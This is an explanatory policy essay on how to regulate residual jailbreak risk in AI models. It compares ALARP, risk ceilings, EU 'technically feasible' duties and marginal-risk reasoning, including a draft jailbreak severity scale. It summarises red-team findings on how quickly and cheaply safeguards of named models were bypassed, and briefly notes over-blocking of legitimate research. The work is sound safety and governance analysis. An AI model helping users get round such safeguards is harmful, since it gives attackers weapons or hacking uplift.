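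A ceiling of this kind shows the developer when to add safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are enough. A ceiling on risk itself would set a standard for that judgment, but it would require an estimate of the risk. A rough estimate would sometimes be enough. If the ceiling were a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, a developer unsure whether its own figure was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 would know that it exceeded the ceiling either way. A rough estimate would not settle the matter if honest estimates fell on both sides of the ceiling, as they probably would for biological misuse. Regulators could then count the uncertainty against the developer, as British regulators do, but the ceiling would often rule out models that might be safe.

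### Everything that is technically feasible

A ceiling on risk gives a developer no reason to improve once it is below that level. A duty to do everything technically feasible would give it one, and European law contains a version of such a duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text of that part of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

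Article 9 would not cover most jailbreaks of a general-purpose chatbot. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or essential services, and the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A chatbot built into a hiring system might still qualify as high-risk.

The duty is also weakened by its qualifiers. It covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, and providers should seek "an appropriate balance" when they put the measures in place. They must evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include many jailbreaks. But the clause requiring them to adopt safety measures covers only risks from a system's intended use, so lawyers could dispute how much providers must do about jailbreaks.

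The Commission's original wording, "as far as possible", was stricter. Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected to it largely because of how the Commission had applied the same phrase to medical devices. Under the international standard for managing risk in these devices, the phrase had meant much the same as ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. In 2010 the Commission objected, and the European version of the standard then required manufacturers to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

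The organisations that certify medical devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to move discussion of economic impact into a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a company had done everything possible, and in practice "state of the art" seems to have meant something close to current good practice in the industry. Companies therefore still considered cost under the strict rule, but less openly, and the standard they had to meet depended partly on the industry's own habits.

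This evidence is partly anecdotal, and it doesn't show how many companies hid their calculations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also admit that strict wording has symbolic force, which may discourage companies from settling every doubt in favour of saving money. But they think a rule that openly weighs cost, with a heavy bias towards safety, would earn more trust, and they suggest ALARP as a possible compromise.

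The literal duty has a worse problem when applied to jailbreaks, because it is almost always technically feasible to block more requests. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, so a duty to do everything feasible would have required it to keep blocking them. The same duty would require blocking nearly all questions about hacking, chemistry and any other subject with dangerous uses, which would leave the model of little use to anyone.

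Medical device law avoids this result by defining "as far as possible" to exclude measures that would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. A manufacturer does not have to reduce the power of an electrosurgical tool until it stops working. The draft AI Act left out this definition. If lawmakers restored it and still excluded economic considerations, a developer could not use expense as a reason to avoid longer testing, but it could leave a doctor's questions unblocked because the doctor needs the answers. This is nearly the reverse of ALARP, under which a company may count its own costs but not its users' losses. The restored version is probably the most attractive form of the duty for AI misuse, though someone would still have to weigh the doctor's benefit against the risk.

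The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* has a related principle for general-purpose models. Its signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with something less advanced. The Code treats the state of the art as going beyond best practice, whereas British regulators start from good practice.

An EU directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure their workers' safety and health. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires this only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In 2005 the European Commission took the United Kingdom to court to have that qualification declared unlawful. The Commission argued that it gave employers an escape clause, according to Agence Europe's *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007).

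The European Court of Justice dismissed the European Commission's case in June 2007. According to WLR Daily's summary, *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), the directive did not require employers to be liable regardless of fault, and the Commission had not shown that the British wording breached it.

The ruling supports ALARP less strongly than the title of the Health and Safety Executive's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) suggests. The Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, not that employers ought to weigh safety against cost. McDonald warned in *Being reasonable* (2007) that employers might still face a tougher test because of the Advocate General's earlier opinion in the case. The case also concerned employers' duties to their own workers, so it settles little about what an AI developer owes to strangers.

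### No release until the safeguards are proven

A developer could also withhold a dangerous capability until it has shown that its safeguards work. Some of the strongest arguments for this come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. The paper presents the writers' own views, not those of MIRI as a whole.

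The policies they examined follow a common pattern. A company lists the dangers it can foresee, tests its models for each one, and adds safeguards when a test detects a danger. This works only if the list includes every important danger, the tests detect those dangers, and the safeguards hold. A company that was 90% sure of each step would be only about 73% sure of all three, assuming the steps fail independently. Yet Collman and colleagues found that the policies made little or no allowance for dangers that the list omits or the tests fail to detect. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because a user may find a better way to elicit it.

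None of the five policies stated how much residual risk the company would accept. The MIRI researchers argue that established industries do better. NASA, for example, frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. The researchers suspect that AI companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist. This is plausible but hard to test, since a company that couldn't estimate the risk wouldn't publish a number either.

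FAR.AI failed to break two of the four leading models it tested in 2026, so Collman and colleagues' claim that jailbreak protections tend to "crumple within days or minutes" of a model's release is now too sweeping. But the result shows only that FAR.AI did not break those two models with the time and money it had.

Their remedy is less absolute than their criticism might suggest, because in principle it lets a company weigh benefits against risks as long as it does so in public. They want each company to publish its estimates of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the residual risk it will accept, even if some of the numbers are guesses. The company should then stop, or explain why continuing is worth the risk. They expect that honest estimates would rule out building much more powerful models. That conclusion depends mainly on the danger of humans losing control of AI,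 so people who worry only about misuse may not share it.

If the demand for proof applies only to misuse, it need not keep a whole model off the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 but withheld most of the model's help with biology, then relaxed the restriction after building a more accurate classifier. This is close to what supporters of the rule want, except that Anthropic itself decided when the new classifier was good enough.

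A demand for proof that safeguards are sufficient depends on what counts as proof. If it means showing that no jailbreak can succeed, no developer can currently provide it, and the public would never get help with any subject that has a dangerous use. If it means strong evidence that safeguards rarely fail, someone must say how rarely, and the developer is back to comparing an uncertain estimate with a ceiling. The demand still puts the onus on the developer when the evidence is poor, because the developer must wait. ALARP also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but requires it to prove that a further safeguard would cost too much, not that the existing ones are sufficient.

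Companies have found it hard to keep promises to stop. Anthropic once pledged to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and Collman and colleagues criticised it for dropping the pledge. It later also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining that change at length. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were unjustifiable.

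A company that pauses alone loses sales while its competitors carry on. If one of them offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that instead, and the pause may do little to make the public safer. This is a good reason to doubt individual companies' promises, but a much weaker objection to a limit that a government imposes on all of them.

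## The case for counting only the risk a model adds

When a developer blocks a jailbreak, it protects the public only if attackers cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. If a free program already finds a certain flaw in a piece of software, a model that also finds it gives attackers nothing new. Supporters of counting only added risk conclude that developers should judge a jailbreak by its marginal risk:

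**marginal risk = risk with the jailbroken model − risk without it**

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models whose weights anyone can download. If such a model only repeats what people can already easily get elsewhere, its release adds very little risk. Koessler and colleagues also usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than dangers it creates. Criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, so it makes little sense to blame a model for every break-in. But they want the increase stated as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

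### Compared with what?

The risk without the model is called the baseline, and the amount of risk the model adds depends heavily on which baseline a developer picks. Suppose that criminals would carry out 100 successful cyberattacks on hospitals a year if AI did not exist. They would manage 120 with the help that existing models give when their safeguards work. But they actually manage 150, because they can jailbreak the most weakly protected of those models. A new model, once jailbroken, would raise the total to 155.

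| Baseline | Attacks a year at the baseline | Attacks counted as added |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 100 | 55 |
| Existing models, with working safeguards | 120 | 35 |
| The weakest model on the market | 150 | 5 |

The new model is the same in every row, but it looks eleven times as dangerous in the first as in the last.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the first baseline. For crimes such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, it estimates the risk if attackers make no significant use of AI, then the risk if all of them use it fully. This comparison is a good way to estimate the total harm from AI, but it is less useful to a single developer, which cannot undo what other companies have released.

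A baseline of existing models is closer to what the developer controls, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it is unclear whose models it should include. If a company may include its own, it can create a risk with one release and treat that risk as given when it assesses the next. The weakest-model baseline best reflects how attackers behave, since they can choose the easiest tool, but it also lets the most careless developer set the standard for everyone else.

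Ziosi and colleagues found that developers don't agree on what to compare a model with when measuring marginal risk. Some use human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others use their own previous model or a competitor's. Two companies can therefore both report a small marginal risk and mean different things.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published as an early draft in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to build marginal risk into a rule for jailbreaks, though it covers only hacking. Anthropic is developing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and hopes it will give companies and governments a common way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

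An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon it could cause serious harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
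| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

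Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak would score high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponization if it could produce work that impresses a professional hacker, but only with an expert writing the prompts. Capability gain is lower if the model produces a hundred supposed flaws and only a hacking expert can tell which five are real, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

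The assessor adds the four scores to place the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a serious, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no fix in sight, or because attackers could combine it with other known jailbreaks.

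*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields only a basic database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Marginal risk determines the result by itself only when it is zero, because otherwise its score is added to the others. A jailbreak that gives attackers a little extra help could therefore still score fairly high if it is broad, easy to use and public. This is sensible, since a small advantage shared by thousands of criminals may do more harm than a large one known to a single researcher. But it makes the distinction between no extra help and a little very important, and the draft leaves that to judgement.

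Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would add no capability, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Nobody may use discretion to lower a jailbreak's calculated level, but the level can fall at a later assessment if other tools have improved. A jailbreak that the developer never fixed might eventually drop to CJS-0 this way.

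*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the four axes as a solid foundation but identifies two weaknesses. First, the scale ignores where a model is running, although a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can change a company's live systems. Second, the companies whose models are being scored are writing the scale. The article would prefer that an independent industry body maintain it.

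The independence problem is particularly serious for capability gain. A company under pressure over a jailbreak has a reason to say that other models can do the same, as Anthropic did during the dispute over Fable 5. The claim may well be true, but someone other than the company should check it.

### Relaxing safeguards when competitors do

At least two leading developers account for competitors' behaviour in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. Stelling and colleagues examined this clause, under which OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has released such a model, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

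Google DeepMind's clause is looser. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework lets the company use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deployment decisions. They marked the company down because the framework gives no method for measuring those increases. Both clauses date from 2025, and companies often revise these policies.

OpenAI's conditions prevent it from having the weakest safeguards of any developer, but they still allow safeguards to decline gradually. If the weakest competitor drops its safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own and still be the stricter of the two. Much then depends on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

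### How this differs from ALARP

ALARP also considers what a measure achieves. If all attackers would switch to another model, blocking a jailbreak prevents little harm, and a British inspector would not demand an expensive fix. So the two approaches can agree about a particular jailbreak.

ALARP differs from counting only added risk because it starts with good practice, whatever a company's competitors do. A chemical company cannot excuse a leaking valve by pointing to a leak at a competitor's plant. If a regulator had recognised classifiers as good practice for AI, a developer would need them, or something equally effective, even if a free model without them could give the same dangerous answers. A developer that counts only added risk can stop working on a jailbreak as soon as it finds that the jailbreak adds none.

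ALARP also gives more weight to small benefits. Suppose a fix would prevent £1 million of expected harm if attackers had no other model to use, but 95% of that harm would happen anyway because they would switch to another one. The fix is then worth £50,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would require it unless it cost more than £500,000. A developer that weighed added risk evenly against cost would pay at most £50,000, and one that rounded the gain down to zero because the help was "already available" would pay nothing.

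One weakness in the comparison with a chemical plant favours the marginal view. Two leaking plants release more gas than one, but an attacker who already has one helpful model may gain almost nothing from a second. ALARP developed around hazards that mostly add together, so a regulator applying it to jailbreaks would have to estimate how many attackers would switch to another model if blocked.

Established safety practice includes a rule that resembles the marginal view. Ziosi and colleagues mention GAMAB, a European transport principle named from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. But a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one and removes its risk, whereas a new AI model is added to the models people can already use.

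### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to the marginal view is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, ten successive releases can multiply it by about 2.6. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight models, and warn that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". Ziosi and colleagues describe the same worry as a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

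This can get worse if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

A strict version of the rule, under which a model may add no risk, would avoid the compounding if every developer followed it. But one developer that ignored the rule would raise the baseline for all the others.

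The Chinese company Moonshot provides a recent example of how this works. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its new open-weight model, so that the release would not push the limits of what free models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

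| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts left Moonshot's model slightly worse at this than DeepSeek's, when it would otherwise have been better. Marginal reasoning made Moonshot more careful than it might otherwise have been, which counts in favour of that reasoning. Yet the model Moonshot released was still more than twice as successful as its predecessor from July. If DeepSeek had not released its model, K3 would still have been the best free model, and the same reasoning would have called for much deeper cuts.

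The baseline can rise without the danger growing. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), notes that today's advanced hacking capability may later become ordinary defensive practice. This partly happened with Log4Shell, a flaw that both attackers and defenders can now find easily.

In biology, by contrast, a model's marginal risk can fall because the world has become more dangerous. If a free model explained how to make a dangerous pathogen, the next model to explain it would add little risk, but people would be no safer from the disease. A measure of capability gain cannot distinguish this from the Log4Shell case, because it compares a model with attackers' other tools and does not account for whether defenders have caught up.

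One remedy is to use two baselines. A developer could compare against existing models when deciding about a single jailbreak. A regulator could track the total risk against a fixed baseline, such as a world without AI, and set a ceiling on it. The regulator would then notice a slow rise that no single company caused, though estimating the total risk and enforcing the ceiling would be difficult.

### What attackers can already reach

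The marginal view depends on good evidence about what attackers can get elsewhere. Two tests by FAR.AI suggest that they can get a lot. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It refused every direct harmful request, but under jailbreaks it gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One of the jailbreaks had been public since the previous version of the model and still worked.

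In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported much the same about Moonshot's new model in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once its safeguards were bypassed. This sets it well apart from the strongest closed models on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

So with a little effort, anyone can get these open models to answer. The percentages do not measure how much the answers help, since an attacker may learn no more from a forbidden answer than from a textbook. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

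Better comparisons exist for hacking. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap between open and closed models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

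A gap of a few months can still matter a great deal. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test using flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

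The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so these results give a rough idea of what attackers could do with a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, such a jailbreak would have given them abilities that the best free model lacked. So even on the weakest-model baseline, the developers of the most capable models had good reason to keep their safeguards strong. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed the gap since, although Moonshot says it remains behind the best closed models.

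### The cost of blocking what is freely available

Supporters of the marginal view reply to critics that blocking help attackers can already get for free mainly inconveniences people who obey the rules. This applies especially to finding software flaws, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better for Fable 5 to find it too, so that someone can repair it. The company aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss.

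Anthropic follows this reasoning only partly. It tries to block every request to write ransomware or other malware, even if another model would help, because such work helps attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's buffer also catches some work that other models would do. Resilient Cyber's writer triggered it while looking for research on jailbreaks.

The reply is fairly convincing for routine work on software security, where blocking clearly harms defenders and attackers have good alternatives. But "protects nobody" is an overstatement. Some would-be attackers will not know which other model to use, or will give up after a refusal. A capable model may also save time by combining pieces of information that are each easy to find, and a large saving of time or expertise counts as a gain on the CJS scale.

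Blocking can also make misuse harder to detect. The developer of a closed model can search its records for signs of criminal use, but can't observe a criminal who downloads an open model instead. When the same help is available elsewhere, a developer may do more good by answering and watching for suspicious patterns than by sending the user to a model that nobody monitors.

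## Can the residual risk be measured well enough to weigh?

ALARP, a ceiling on risk and the marginal view all need at least a rough idea of how large the risk is. For jailbreaks, an estimate has to combine four quantities:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of getting through × added chance that the attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds**

The third quantity is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model's help than with the tools already available. An error in any of the four quantities produces a proportional error in the estimate of expected harm. If ten times as many people try as the developer thinks, the expected harm is ten times as large.

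The evidence for the four links is very uneven:

| Link | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Partly observable, because cybercrime is common | A guess from a handful of past cases |
| Getting through | Tested, for particular kinds of attacker | Tested, for particular kinds of attacker |
| Uplift | Partly tested, by giving other models the same task | Tests of knowledge and problem-solving, then a guess about real attacks |
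| Harm | Losses from past attacks give some guidance | A guess, because the feared attack has never happened |

### How often attackers get through

Testers have focused mostly on the second link, but they measure it in different ways. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, found no agreed method for judging whether safeguards work or for comparing them across models.

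The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) often reports how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Xander Davies, who works there, said in December 2025 that every system tested had eventually failed. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time also varied by subject, from about 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and Davies credits the gains to developers' investment in safeguards.

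In April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed.

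Reports about Anthropic's Fable 5 seem to conflict. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, AISI and other organisations had tested its new models for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Yet CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, wrote that AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours. CNAS wrote this directly after describing the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so a reader could easily assume that the Fable 5 jailbreak was also universal.

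Both accounts are accurate. CNAS did not call the Fable 5 jailbreak universal, and AISI's statement, which Anthropic printed in its *System Card* (2026), describes what testers achieved with it. Within a few hours, AISI's testers could get the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to finish a long task, so the jailbreak was not universal.

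Still, a criminal who only wanted questions answered might have found the partial jailbreak useful. AISI was still working on it when Fable 5 launched, and thought changes might make it succeed on long tasks. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the later Fable 5.1. This is a different claim, because severity depends on more than breadth.

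The difference between AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 and its days of work on Fable 5 does not measure the models' relative robustness, because AISI said that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

Anthropic reported several other tests of these safeguards:

- In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against an older model with similar safeguards, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones.
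- An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, two earlier models with weaker safeguards.
- A testing firm, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting a jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards. It then used the older model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

This is good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse for hacking than its predecessors. It is weaker evidence about determined criminals, because the contestants lacked the access needed for heavily automated attacks.

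### What it costs to find a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models, measured money instead of expert time. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They used 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking, and tried the attacks on small samples first to save money. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields.

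| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, since FAR.AI found no jailbreak to price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the costs show how hard a jailbreak is to find for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. None of the four is a market price.

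The ranking is probably more reliable than the counts. FAR.AI used an AI system to grade the answers, and a human check of 600 answers found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In biology it missed 33%. If it missed a third of every attack's successes in biology, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. But the grader may still have missed some in Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI found none.

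A bigger limitation is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, leaving out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. Those methods work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run. Results for GPT-5.5 show how much this may matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the model with any of its 1,500 attacks, about two months after AISI had found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but the two teams were also simulating very different attackers.

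Another benchmark, *aiXamine* (2026), shows the same pattern within a single set of tests. On a scale where 100 is best, Grok 4.1 scored 99 against one group of fixed attacks and 38 against an adaptive one. Gemini 3 scored 95 and 20. A developer could honestly describe either model as very robust or very weak, depending on which score it quoted.

### Why a success rate is not a risk

The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these results for models released in November 2026:

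| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A 1.4% chance sounds small, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same chance and none affected the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

**1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 76%**

Attempts are not independent in practice, so two models with the same published failure rate, say 1.4% of attempts, can pose different risks. If the first model fails at random, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 76% chance of getting through. If the second always fails against the 1.4% of attackers who know a certain trick, and never against anyone else, an attacker picked at random has only a 1.4% chance of breaking it, however often he tries.

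Gray Swan's public competitions suggest that real models are somewhere between the two. In one set of its figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. At more than 1,200 attempts per person, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once if attempts were independent and evenly shared. Only 1,179 people (26%) did. Many of the others may have tried a few times and left, which would explain part of the gap. But those who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, which suggests that skill matters and that people reuse attacks that work.

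Dependence can also make the risk higher than the simple calculation suggests. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people with no skill can copy it, and their chance of success may rise from almost zero to almost 100% until the developer fixes it. But a developer may also ban an attacker long before the hundredth attempt. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 76%.

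Even a perfect estimate of how often attackers get through would leave the other three links unmeasured. Frequent failures might be harmless because the model's answers are useless, while a model that rarely fails might still be dangerous because a single failure could help someone start an epidemic.

### How many people try, and how much the help matters

Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers used models to plan shootings and bombings, and in which governments used them for cyberattacks. These cases show that people try to misuse models, but not how often. Developers can search their own records for suspicious requests, though they will tend to miss the people who disguise their purpose best.

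The record of biological attacks is very short. A religious group in Oregon spread salmonella in salad bars in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993, and someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001. None of these started an epidemic. No one can use a few cases over several decades to estimate how many people would attempt an attack each year if a model could guide them.

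Uplift is easier to study in hacking, because testers can give the same task to a weaker model. When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to demonstrate an attack on one. Anthropic gave the task to other models, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

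Anthropic, again judging its own product, gave a similar answer when another researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that a review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to generate truly dangerous content.

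In biology, the usual tests measure what a model knows. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that models had quickly reached the top of the public benchmarks, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skill. High scores remove one of the main reasons for thinking that a novice couldn't make a weapon, but they don't establish that a novice could, because the benchmarks still leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult.

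Even a developer with full access to its own model can struggle to judge this. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. But it called the conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

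### Turning red-team effort into estimated harm

A safety case is one way to combine the four links. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for military equipment, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the ministry's definition to AI misuse.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch an example safety case for a hypothetical developer. They focus on novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

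Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system, then tries to get the model to answer these requests, and the developer records how long it takes to get each answer. A separate team measures how much time an attacker would lose by being banned and having to open new accounts. Together these tests measure how much time the safeguards add to an attack.

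The developer then estimates how that delay affects the chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 requests and could get through five a day if the model had no safeguards. He would finish in 60 days. If evading the safeguards adds 100 days, he needs 160. Some attackers will give up before then, having learned less.

In mathematical terms, let *p(t)* be the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time *t*, and let *f(t)* describe how long different attackers are willing to persist. The average chance of success is

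**P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

and the harm the model adds is

**added harm = attempts per year × harm per success × (P with the model − P without it)**

The following invented numbers show how this works. They assume ten attempts a year and 100,000 deaths from each successful one.

| Situation | Average chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
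| Model without safeguards | 10 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Model with safeguards | 2 in 10,000 | 200 |

The safeguards prevent 800 expected deaths a year, and the model still adds 100. At HSE's old value of £1.25 million per death, the remaining harm is £125 million a year. A further safeguard that halved it would be worth £62.5 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt that safeguard unless it cost more than £625 million a year.

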